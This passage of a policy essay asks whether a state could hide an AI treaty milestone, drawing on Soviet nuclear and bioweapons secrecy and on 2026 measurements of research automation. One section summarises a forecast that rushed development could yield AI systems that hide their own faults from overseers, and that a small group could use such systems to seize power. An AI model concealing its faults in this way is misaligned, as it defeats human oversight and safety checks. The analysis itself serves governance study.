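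After Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, Tass, the official Soviet news agency, suggested that foreigners might have noticed large-scale blasting for power stations, mines, canals and roads. It added that the Soviet Union had possessed the secret of the atomic weapon since 1947, according to *GRAVE DOUBTS HELD*, a New Zealand Press Association report printed that week. The Soviet government had concealed the test, but once it was public, the government had more to gain from looking strong, so it exaggerated how long it had had the bomb.

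American officials responded to a claim about 1947 by saying that their instruments would have detected any earlier explosion. This was overconfident because, by Burr's account, the surveillance network began operating routinely only around the spring of 1949.

The United States had also kept its first test secret in July 1945, during the war. Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues (2011) note in *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race* that Soviet spies had kept Moscow well informed about it.

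The comparison with AI is weakest on detection, because a crossing leaves no debris for planes to collect. Without the debris, the Americans would have had to rely on their intelligence estimates, which were poor. CIA analysts thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for a first Soviet test, and they repeated this on 20 September, three weeks after the test. CIA officers had obtained details of German production of a metal used to process uranium, but the analysts had not taken them into account. If a crossing were hidden, B's evidence would be more like those production details than like the debris.

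### Could automated research stay secret?

Much of the debate about secrecy in AI concerns an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that they soon surpass human abilities in most fields. The debate has mainly been about companies hiding such an explosion from the public. A hidden crossing is a narrower case, because A's government would know about it.

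A hidden crossing would probably be discovered. The work needs huge data centres and a lot of electricity, and hundreds of employees might notice the change. Companies can raise money more easily when they have a popular product to show investors, and they may need customers to use their best models in order to improve them. Foreign intelligence agencies will also be looking for signs of a crossing.

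None of these reasons is decisive. From outside, a data centre that serves customers looks much like one running internal research, and a company could build most of its centres before the explosion began. It could earn money from weaker models while keeping the best for itself. It would also need fewer people. AI workers cannot talk to a journalist outside work, and the company can read everything they write and erase their memories. If an employee did speak out, many people might dismiss the warning as hype, especially if false rumours of breakthroughs had circulated for years.

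Another objection is that there may be no sudden jump to hide. If AI improves steadily and cheap models can do much of what the best ones do, a secret lead is worth less. And if only one or two companies could manage an intelligence explosion, other governments would know which ones to watch. This seems a better argument against a decisive secret breakthrough than against a hidden crossing, since even gradual progress will eventually pass the treaty's threshold. All of this is speculation about companies that do not yet exist in this form, but the arguments for secrecy look stronger when the secret is kept from the public than when it is kept from a rival state with spies.

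*Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, a post from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, accepts that secrecy is feasible but argues against it. It defines AGI as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. The post predicts that a company that reaches AGI will keep it secret for months while using it to automate further research, because the company's leaders will fear a public backlash, faster competitors and being shut down. It also expects them to tell the White House. A president who already knew would be more likely to see a whistleblower as a traitor than to close the project. If the United States had signed a triggered agreement, this would be a hidden crossing.

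The post warns that only a few dozen people would be checking whether the AI systems were trustworthy. Hurried, largely automated development would probably produce some systems that actively prevented people from noticing their faults, and the few people in charge might wrongly conclude that the systems were safe. Even if they were safe, a tiny group would control them and could use them to seize power. The post therefore proposes that companies publish their best internal test results after reaching a set score, give at least ten thousand outside researchers access to the models they use internally, and publish their case that the work is safe. It estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower on the safety problem.

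The author once thought that announcing milestones would make rivals race harder, but now expects them to race about as hard as they can regardless. The author also thinks China would find out anyway, as Moscow learned of the Manhattan Project even though it was kept secret from Congress. If so, silence would not get A what the Soviet leaders wanted from it in 1949. A could still avoid the inspectors and the slowdown, unless B was able and willing to act on what its spies had found. The safety argument also gives A's leaders a selfish reason to be open, since they too would suffer if the systems escaped control. The AI Futures Project argues that developers should be open, but it forecasts that they will choose secrecy.

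### What companies announce today

Companies disclose some of their progress toward automating AI research. In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, OpenAI said it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In November it published estimates of how often its agents complete research tasks unaided.

Announcements like OpenAI's are weak evidence about what a state would do under a triggered agreement. They can attract investors, customers and staff, and they currently activate no treaty obligations. Under the agreement, a similar statement could start the slowdown, so a company that now has reason to exaggerate its progress would have reason to understate it. The government would also be the one deciding whether to notify B. It has less need to impress investors than the company does, and it could order the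 company to stop publishing.

Even without a treaty, companies do not announce everything immediately. The AI Futures Project guesses that three to nine months typically pass between a frontier capability's first appearance and its announcement. If the lead window is only a few months long, an ordinary delay could last the whole window.

Public targets may make a company's later silence more noticeable. If OpenAI stopped reporting its progress in early 2028, people would ask why. The company could answer that the research was taking longer than expected, which happens often enough to be believable.

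## Why it may be unclear whether the milestone has been reached

A can most easily keep hiding that it has reached the milestone when it can argue that it hasn't. Suppose B's intelligence agencies obtain a document showing that AI systems write 90 percent of the code at A's leading company. A can reply that coding is only part of research, that people still choose the projects, or that much of the code is for experiments nobody would otherwise have bothered to run. Each reply may be true, and A can let the facts come out while still denying that they amount to reaching the milestone.

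Even experts with no treaty to evade disagree about the progress of AI automation. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2025 workshop at which some participants expected rapid progress towards highly automated research and others expected an early plateau. The two groups made different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data might not settle their disagreement. Most of the data came from "patchy, voluntary" company releases. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published much more, enough to test some possible thresholds on real figures.

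### The share of tasks AI completes unaided

The most literal way to measure "most of the AI research" is to count tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the November sequel to its September report of the same name, does this for its agents, which are AI systems that carry out work in many steps. Researchers gave the agents tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours, and in October the agents completed an estimated 46 percent of them without human intervention, up from 23 percent in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported that success also varied with the kind of work.

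Suppose the trigger is 50 percent of tasks completed unaided.

| Tasks counted | Completed unaided, October 2026 | 50 percent threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 46% | Missed |
| Four to eight hours | 35% | Missed |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | Passed |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% | Missed |

Adding all the tasks together does not solve the problem, because the overall success rate depends on the share of each kind of task. Suppose a company's research consists only of monitoring and serving code, with the success rates in the table. If monitoring makes up 40 percent of the tasks, AI completes 46.6 percent overall, which is below the threshold, but raising that share to half brings the overall rate to 52 percent and puts the company above the threshold with the same AI. The company could also lower the overall rate by logging a week of monitoring as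 one task instead of seven.

OpenAI's own mix changed between March and October. At the average pace since March, the two-to-four-hour figure would pass 50 percent in a little over a month. The Rundown AI notes that stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the rise. An outsider could not tell how much of the change came from better AI.

The count covers only tasks that researchers chose to give to agents. If they handed over 60 percent of their two-to-four-hour tasks and did the rest themselves, agents would be completing about 28 percent of the total. The success rate also depends on whether agents must complete a task unaided for it to count. In OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention, so counting assisted successes would more than double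 the rate.

For that report, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the cases where the outcome was uncertain. Leaving them out could easily matter when the success rate is near a threshold. If a fifth of outcomes were uncertain and agents succeeded in 46 percent of the rest, the true success rate could be anywhere from 37 to 57 percent.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes an index of how much of the company's AI research its model Claude performs, using a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation, that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In August 2026 Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously. It led about 26 percent, meaning that it completed most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised, and was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent,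 according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. If a treaty set the trigger at half of all AI research, Anthropic would be far below it if only fully autonomous work counted, about halfway to it if work Claude led counted, and well past it if collaboration counted.

To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records and messages. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader assigned the levels. Under a treaty, B would have to trust both the company's sample and a grader the company built.

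### The length of task AI can complete

Outsiders can measure how long a task a model can complete, at least for models on sale. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gives models tasks that skilled people have also attempted. It then works out each model's time horizon, which is the human working time needed for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported in November that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace it would reach a 40-hour working week in roughly two months, so a slow evaluation could be out of date by the time the parties read it.

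Kinniment and colleagues also found that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks, so those tasks are less useful for telling strong models apart. Longer tasks would help, but measuring how long each one takes a person means paying experts to spend days on it.

A long time horizon may also be weak evidence of ability at work that is hard to score. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A could argue in good faith that this kind of weakness meant its AI had not automated research, even if the AI could handle a week of programming. However, a model's test results may understate its ability, and the company may have a better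 model that METR has never seen.

### The speed-up of overall progress

Drafters could define the milestone by how much faster AI is improving instead of by who does the work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt so far to measure this. Anthropic gave METR internal metrics on how it trains its models, benchmark scores of unreleased models, and interviews with staff. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the trigger were a doubling of the pace, A and B could cite this result for opposite conclusions, because the estimate is below 2 but the interval extends above it.

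They could also argue about what caused the acceleration. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of it, but this was not a controlled experiment, and a company whose progress speeds up may also have bought more chips. In July, METR (2026) had already warned that it is difficult to work out how much of a faster trend comes from AI's own research. Under a treaty, A could accept the 1.9 figure but attribute the acceleration to its new data centres.

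The answer also depends on which models one looks at. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a single jump with the Mythos model. That argument fails once the internal models are included, but B would normally see only the public ones.

Something like a dispute over whether a trigger has been met has already begun. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, as concluding from METR's assessment and the policy that Anthropic appears to have crossed it. This is only Cotra's reading. But even though Anthropic wrote the threshold and cooperated with the assessment, people have to rely on a partly redacted report to infer whether it crossed the threshold.

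### What the company's researchers think

Researchers are easy to survey and can notice things that a count of tasks would miss, but their answers are poor evidence for a treaty. In May, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report, citing the sample size, the coarse questions, the framing, and earlier research showing that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's case relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including the survey itself and internal tests. Under a treaty, respondents would also know which answer could start a slowdown.

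Even honest and accurate answers about productivity have to be converted into an estimate of overall progress. Researchers who get four times as much done do not make the company progress four times as fast, because experiments still need chips and somebody still has to decide what to try. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that making researchers work about five times faster would be enough. If the observed gain is fourfold, the company is far from doubling its progress on Anthropic's estimate, which implies that a gain of about 40 times is needed, but close to it on Redwood's.

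Much of this disagreement is about bottlenecks. Suppose coding takes half of researchers' time and the other half cannot be sped up or skipped. Then even instant coding would at most double their output. Kwa, a METR researcher, uses this kind of model to infer research gains from the amount of code a company produces, and says that colleagues there disagree with the assumptions.

### Spending on AI labour

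Companies already keep records of their AI usage, which makes spending look more objective, but the amount depends on the prices used to calculate it. By OpenAI's account, its median researcher was using a little over $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 by October. Both figures use the list prices that OpenAI charges customers. A company that makes its own models could halve its reported spending by halving its prices.

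Counting hours avoids the problem with prices but creates another. Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they were doing 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday. If a treaty had defined the milestone as AI doing more than half of all research hours, OpenAI would have reached it around the middle of the year.

Few people would call that automated research, though. OpenAI said in September that people still set its priorities and judged which ideas to pursue, and high-level planning was a minimal fraction of the agents' output. The Rundown AI reported that researchers were still complaining in November about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop". A count of agents' hours gives time spent on a bad idea the same weight as time that leads to a discovery.

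Measuring output would be better, and outsiders can sometimes do it. Epoch AI studied the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each change. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work. This method works only while the company publishes its code, and A could stop the publication.

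### Two thresholds from the research literature

Each of these measures captures only part of the milestone. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) offers more complete definitions from a two-day workshop with 20 experts.

Under one proposed definition, AI agents "automate most internal research and engineering" once a laboratory would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. This definition is clever because it is based on the agents' value rather than a count of tasks. The suggested indicators are how much code agents write on their own, how well they do long tasks (for example, ones that would take human researchers weeks), and how helpful technical staff find them. These indicators have the weaknesses already described.

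OpenAI has asked its staff a very similar question. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Taken at face value, this puts OpenAI a little short of the threshold. But respondents were guessing about a trade that nobody is offering, and their answers presumably depend on which colleagues would leave. The answers are also hard to check, because no company would lay off half its researchers to do so.

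Clymer and colleagues' other threshold concerns danger. AI agents cross it when they can dramatically accelerate improvement in catastrophic capabilities, and the definition has four parts:

- The improvement is quick, for example within a year.
- It leads to AI that could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people.
- It takes less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training.
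- It needs no more human help than a handful of people with generic technical skills could give.

The threshold is less precise than its numbers make it look, because it depends on what agents could do if someone let them. A could always say it doubted the agents would get that far, and B could not prove otherwise without running the experiment. Clymer and colleagues themselves think this threshold may never be crossed.

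They describe both thresholds as communication tools and explicitly not as triggers for action, so it would be unfair to criticise the thresholds for making poor treaty language. They also think increasing automation is unlikely to surprise developers. If they are right, a company will usually have a fair idea of whether it has reached a threshold, even when it cannot prove this to others.

### OpenAI's perplexity yardstick

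Given all this, it is tempting to look for a single number that developers already calculate. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, describes. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and perplexity measures how well it does this:

perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

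where p is the probability the model gave to the text that actually came next. If it always gave the right continuation a probability of one in ten, its perplexity would be 10. Lower is better. Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would adopt common limits using this and other measurements. They would not pass each limit until they had become good enough at understanding and monitoring their AI's behaviour.

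Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's figures in December and offered to collaborate, but raised three objections to limiting perplexity. Developers measure perplexity before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code, so it misses much of what makes models capable. It is also easy to game, and a limit on it would push developers to do more reinforcement learning.

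In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much the first objection matters, using open-weight models, which anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on an index combining many benchmarks still rose about half as fast as the scores of the best open-weight models (52 percent, with a confidence interval of 35 to 75). If the same is true of the leading companies' models, which Ivanov is unsure about, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

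A more basic problem for a triggered agreement is that perplexity does not measure whether humans or AI do the research. Two companies with equally good models could use them very differently. A perplexity trigger would leave less room to argue about what counts as research, but it would be a proxy for the milestone, and A would still report the number.

### Telling doubt from concealment

When A says that it has not reached the milestone, it may not know whether it has, or it may have picked the interpretation that suits it, perhaps while sincerely believing it. This is a hidden crossing only if A's officials think the company has reached the milestone and are hiding this.

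A could have good data and still be honestly unsure whether it has reached the milestone. METR says that much of the evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about it. So B should not treat A's uncertainty as a sign of bad faith.

Self-serving interpretation should leave traces in how A's methods change over time. It would be suspicious if A's company dropped monitoring from its task count in the same month that the total reached 50 percent, or if it told investors that AI does most of the research while telling B that it does not. Honest mistakes should sometimes raise the number and sometimes lower it, so B could also check whether A's revisions nearly always lower it. None of this is conclusive, since a company's task mix can change for other reasons, as OpenAI's did when there was no treaty to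 avoid. It would help if the parties fixed the task list, the graders and the treatment of uncertain outcomes when they signed the treaty, before either knew which choices would favour it.

Signs of deliberate concealment would include an above-threshold internal result that A left out of its report, a second set of figures, or an order to stop running a test just before it was likely to show that A had reached the milestone. Most of this evidence would have to come from inside A.

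Withheld data is a much weaker sign. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a good reason for a company to redact evidence, but a state hiding a crossing could give the same reason. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know that the public version leaves out important evidence. B would be relying on a similarly incomplete version.

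B could therefore ask A to show the full evidence to an evaluator whom both sides accept. If A is honestly unsure, it has less reason to refuse, although it may still worry about trade secrets. A refusal would justify some suspicion, and more if A still refused when the evaluator would report only whether the company was above or below the threshold.

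## How the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union kept a secret biological weapons programme going for at least 17 years after a treaty outlawed it. It was the largest and most sophisticated such programme any country has run, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of a 2012 history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. Legitimate Soviet work looked much like the banned work, since a laboratory that develops an anthrax vaccine also has to grow anthrax. This gave Soviet officials an advantage that A would also have in an argument over the milestone.

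Historians know about the programme mainly from scientists who defected or gave interviews after the Soviet collapse, and from Kremlin papers that a Central Committee official collected. The military's files remain closed. As a result, historians have much better evidence about how the programme stayed secret than about why the leadership wanted it.

### A treaty without inspectors

President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in November 1969. Britain proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone, whereas earlier negotiations had always combined them with chemical weapons. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, and then settled the final wording with the Americans. According to Leitenberg's written testimony to the US Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), the two countries removed on-site verification and a ban on research from the British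 draft.

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975, according to *About the Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The text, which the US non-profit NTI reproduces, bans germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes, so whether a flask of anthrax breaks the rule depends partly on what its owner intends to do with it. Parties had nine months from entry into force to destroy anything forbidden, but the convention provided for no inspections to check that they had. Article XIII, as printed in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1972), also let parties withdraw on three months' notice if they explained which extraordinary events had put their supreme interests at risk, but the Soviet Union never did so.

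The Soviet leadership had already decided to expand its biological weapons programme when it signed the treaty banning such weapons. Leitenberg dates its approval of a "massive expansion" to the very end of 1971, about three months before the signing. Smithson, in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, a study of the Soviet and Iraqi cases, describes a secret decree in 1971, a council set up in 1972 to supervise the work, and a further decree in 1973 that created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that would carry out much of it. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the decision less precisely, to some time between 1969 and 1971, and thinks the 1971 order already called for Biopreparat. In 1974 the government issued another edict, promoting biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry, which gave the new institutes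 an ordinary reason to exist.

The Soviet Union was in breach of the convention from the time it entered into force, when a Soviet diplomat declared that the country had no biological weapons and was doing nothing the treaty prohibited.

Zilinskas lists the high probability of keeping the programme secret as one of six factors behind the Soviet decision to sign the treaty and stay in it while violating it. Secrecy let Moscow appear to comply and preserved the chance of surprising an enemy, but it meant giving up any deterrent value the weapons might have had. In the payoff model's terms, Soviet leaders apparently believed that the detection probability was low, and the treaty did little to raise it. Withdrawing would have alerted everyone that something was going on. This reading is an inference, since no known record shows the leadership comparing secret violation with withdrawal.

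### Keeping tens of thousands of people quiet

Biopreparat's cover was partly true. Many of its plants made medicines and veterinary products for Soviet customers and for export, Smithson reports. But the Ministry of Defence's 15th Directorate funded the organisation, supervised its weapons work and supplied most of its staff. The buildings revealed little from outside. At Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, satellite photographs could show the bunkers but not the ten four-storey fermenters inside one building.

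The programme had four levels of access. Most new scientists believed they had taken ordinary research jobs, studying how a virus or a bacterium causes disease. They found it odd that they could not discuss their work with the laboratory next door, and some guessed the reason. At the second level, officials told them that their work would help defend the country against an aggressive American weapons programme. They learned that the work was offensive only at the third level, and at the fourth they received details of particular weapons and some of the links between them. They signed a secrecy pledge each time. Few people knew everything that went on even in their own institute.

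The false story at the second level hid information and probably also gave people who were uneasy about the work a patriotic reason to continue. By the time they learned the truth, they were already implicated.

This system also limited how much any defector could reveal. Even managers at Biopreparat lacked the clearance to learn about top-level decisions, according to Zilinskas, and the programme was classified higher than nuclear weapons because it was about to become illegal. In the early 1990s, American researchers interviewed senior Soviet military planners about Cold War strategy and published the results in two volumes, neither of which contains the word "biological".

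The state could also isolate and frighten the programme's staff. Many lived in closed cities that did not appear on maps. The KGB, the Soviet security service, guarded the sites and spied on the workers, and only a few of the most trusted could travel abroad. Good pay and access to special shops encouraged staff to stay, and many who objected to the work believed they could not safely quit. A scientist who wanted to expose the programme had no free newspaper or independent legislator to approach.

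A government whose AI researchers work for private companies, change jobs and travel freely could not easily copy this part of the system. It could more easily copy the false explanations and the levels of access.

Smithson puts the programme's workforce at about 65,000, spread over 40 to 50 facilities, against roughly 500 people in Iraq's.

| Part of the programme | Staff | Sites |
|---|---|---|
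| Biopreparat | About 30,000 | Just under 40 |
| Ministry of Defence | About 15,000 | A dozen or so |
| Ministry of Agriculture | About 10,000 | Six |
| Ministry of Health | No figure | Roughly a dozen |
| Academy of Sciences | No figure | Five |

The three staff numbers add up to 55,000, which leaves 10,000 people for the other bodies. The sites add up to about 75, which is more than the total of 40 to 50. Perhaps some of the institutes did so little weapons work that they do not count towards that total. Leitenberg also gives 40 to 50 facilities, but for the defence, agriculture and health ministries and Biopreparat together, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea.

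The programme was certainly huge, but its exact size is still uncertain. Smithson's numbers rest partly on the memoir of Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, who defected in 1992. The CIA and the US Defense Department concluded that Alibek exaggerated how much germ material the country could or did produce each year, although Western visitors later found enormous capacity at plants such as Stepnogorsk. Smithson also repeats an account in which a 1988 decision assigned smallpox and plague to the SS-18, an intercontinental missile, but Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviet Union ever had a biological warhead for such a missile.

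### The accident at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, workers at Compound 19, a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk, failed to replace a filter in a vent, and anthrax spores escaped into the neighbourhood. At least 68 people died, according to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001).

Within ten days the authorities were blaming contaminated meat, and a district epidemiologist told hospital doctors that people had eaten it. Officials gathered the patients in an emptied military hospital, ordered vaccinations and barred mourners from the funerals. Crews bulldozed parts of the compound or covered them with asphalt.

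The lie about infected meat was plausible because anthrax occurred naturally in the region, people can catch it from infected meat, and vets had reported dead animals before doctors reported dead people. Foreigners could not go and check because Sverdlovsk was closed to them.

News of an accident reached the West in October 1979 through a small Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt. American analysts then re-examined satellite images and intercepted communications from that spring and found roadblocks, decontamination trucks and a visit by the defence minister. They had held these clues for about half a year without recognising their significance.

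The clues were inconclusive. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long supported banning biological weapons, to examine the evidence, and he doubted the agency's conclusion. An American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk reported seeing nothing unusual. Other scientists noted that the spores might have come from defensive research, which the convention allowed. In 1988 Soviet scientists presented autopsy data at meetings Meselson had arranged in the United States, and the following year he told a Senate hearing that the evidence favoured the Soviet account.

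This argument was harder for Washington to win because the Reagan administration had also accused Soviet allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, a charge that turned out to be unsubstantiated. Wampler and Blanton think this probably strengthened Meselson's doubts about the anthrax claim, which came from the same agencies.

Meselson reached Sverdlovsk only in 1992. Autopsy slides showed the damage typical of inhaled anthrax, and a map showed that nearly all the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of Compound 19. Meselson published the finding in 1994, fifteen years after the accident, but experts still disagreed about how much anthrax had escaped. Meselson estimated between a few milligrams and a gram, which is little enough that it could have come from defensive research. A US intelligence booklet had suggested 10 kilograms, more than a million times Meselson's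 lowest estimate.

The accident did not stop the programme. Boris Yeltsin, then the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk and later president of Russia, recalled raising the matter with Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB. By Yeltsin's account, Andropov telephoned the defence minister and ordered the production facilities scrapped, but the military moved the laboratories elsewhere. Production continued at Stepnogorsk with a more lethal strain.

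### A defector, fifteen approaches and no result

For most of this period, Western intelligence on the programme was poor. In 1969 the CIA believed the Soviet military was sceptical of biological weapons. By the 1980s American agencies had linked at least seven military facilities to the programme and identified the council that supervised it. But the CIA's head of arms control said the estimates "never had a whole lot of credibility".

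In late October 1989, fourteen and a half years after the Biological Weapons Convention entered into force, Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. (Zilinskas gives March 1989, but the other accounts agree on October.) Pasechnik described a programme far larger than the British and Americans had imagined, including work on genetically engineered germs. Both governments had assumed that a country with nuclear weapons would not bother with biological ones.

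American officials were slow to believe, or even to question, émigré scientists who had worked on the programme. When Alibek later described engineering germs to resist known medicines, an American army specialist dismissed it as "sheer fantasy". Officials took the account seriously only after a veteran of the old American weapons programme joined the interviews. Another émigré scientist, Serguei Popov, had been in the United States for eight years before intelligence officers questioned him.

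The British and American governments responded cautiously to Pasechnik's information. President Bush did not raise it with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at their December 1989 summit. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, notes that Bush had other pressing matters to discuss, including the future of Germany and Gorbachev's weakening position at home. The British and American ambassadors delivered a joint protest, or démarche, in Moscow on 14 May 1990. Leitenberg dates this to mid-March, but the internal Soviet papers that Hoffman published support the May date.

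Those papers also show Soviet officials arguing over whether to admit anything. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry circulated a draft proposal to tell Western governments that Moscow was looking into the Sverdlovsk accident, and to share some information with the Americans. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict all the country's previous statements that it had never had biological weapons. The next day a deputy foreign minister withdrew the language as "unfortunate ambiguous wording". After years of denial, even a small admission was risky because it would have exposed the earlier lies as well as the weapons.

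Soviet leaders continued to deny the programme. In May 1990, Secretary of State James Baker gave the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, a paper on it during a drive outside Moscow. Shevardnadze replied that "he didn't think it could be so" and promised to check. In June Gorbachev told Margaret Thatcher that the country apparently had facilities working in this field, but "not quite in this direction", according to slides hosted by the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2011) from a talk by Hoffman. In late July officials met twice to prepare Shevardnadze's formal answer. The draft, *Comrade Shevardnadze's response to J. Baker's memo* (1990), states: "We have no biological weapons." Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 on which British and American leaders or officials pressed Moscow, without success, to shut the programme down.

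It is less clear who was deceiving whom inside the Kremlin. Leitenberg says that Politburo documents prove "with absolute certainty" that Gorbachev knew of the illegal programme. Hoffman calls Gorbachev's role unclear before 15 May 1990, when Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for military industry, sent a memo that gave a very selective history. Both describe Soviet officials lying to their own leaders. The president of a state that hides a crossing could likewise know that something is being hidden but have no reliable account of what.

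In 1991 Moscow let British and American experts visit some of the sites. Staff memorised cover stories and removed what they could. Smithson reports that Gorbachev had stipulated that weapons work should resume after the visits. The visitors still noticed chambers for testing aerosols and explosions, and containment much stronger than the work their hosts described would have needed. They left more suspicious, but their hosts had not admitted to a weapons programme.

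### After the admission

The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, and within weeks Russia's president, Yeltsin, conceded the breach. In May 1992 he told an interviewer, "We are still deceiving you, Mr. Bush." Yeltsin had promised to end the programme, but some Russian experts were doing everything they could to hide the truth from him. He never dismissed the military officials who had run the programme.

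By September, the United States and Britain were saying that the programme had continued, and they pressed Russia into agreeing to the Trilateral Statement, which committed it to open its military biological facilities and began the Trilateral process. Experts made further visits to Biopreparat and other non-military sites in 1993 and 1994, but Russian negotiators stalled over access to military sites until the talks ended in 1996. Smithson faults London and Washington for applying too little political and economic pressure. Leitenberg puts more of the blame on Russia, and on a president who had lost interest in the subject.

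Western aid converted the Biopreparat and agricultural sites to civilian work. According to Leitenberg, visitors who came with the aid could confirm what those sites were doing, but no one has been able to do this at the three main military laboratories. Russia again officially denies that the Soviet Union ever had an offensive programme. A US assessment in 2025 concluded that Russia was "extensively modernizing" facilities inherited from that programme.

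Discovery therefore did not end the breach. Soviet leaders kept lying for the two years between Pasechnik's defection and the Soviet collapse. The largest cuts came in 1991, when the economy fell apart and money ran short even for this programme. The payoff model treats getting caught as a single outcome with a known penalty, but here the penalty depended on what the United States and Britain were willing to do. They wanted Gorbachev's cooperation on Germany and arms control, and they kept their complaints quiet. That probably made exposure less damaging for Moscow, although nobody can show that a louder response would have worked.

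### Why Moscow chose to cheat

Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed former weapons scientists for more than a decade but could not determine why the Soviet leadership wanted biological weapons or whom it meant to use them against.

One explanation is that Soviet leaders believed the Americans were cheating too. All the scientists interviewed had sat through KGB briefings claiming that the United States was still developing biological weapons. In August 1972 a Soviet delegation toured a former American weapons facility that was becoming a cancer research centre. The conversion had barely started, and the Soviet health minister complained that the visit was superficial. But the most senior intelligence officials saw the raw reports, and Zilinskas thinks they must have known that the American programme had closed. People who received only the briefings may have sincerely believed that the Americans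 were cheating, and that belief may have been useful to the people who wrote the briefings.

The United States had encouraged this belief. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement in November 1969, they also used a double agent to tell Soviet intelligence that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA did not learn of this until early 1971, and the effort ended by the middle of the year. In *Polyakov's Run*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Garthoff (2000) asked whether the deception had backfired.

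Leitenberg testified that the deception did not influence the decision to violate the convention, based on interviews with former Politburo staff, diplomats and senior weapons scientists. He also notes that Soviet intelligence never found a site in the United States where biological weapons work could have been going on. The Kremlin papers provide no evidence either way, since they begin in 1986, about fifteen years after the decision.

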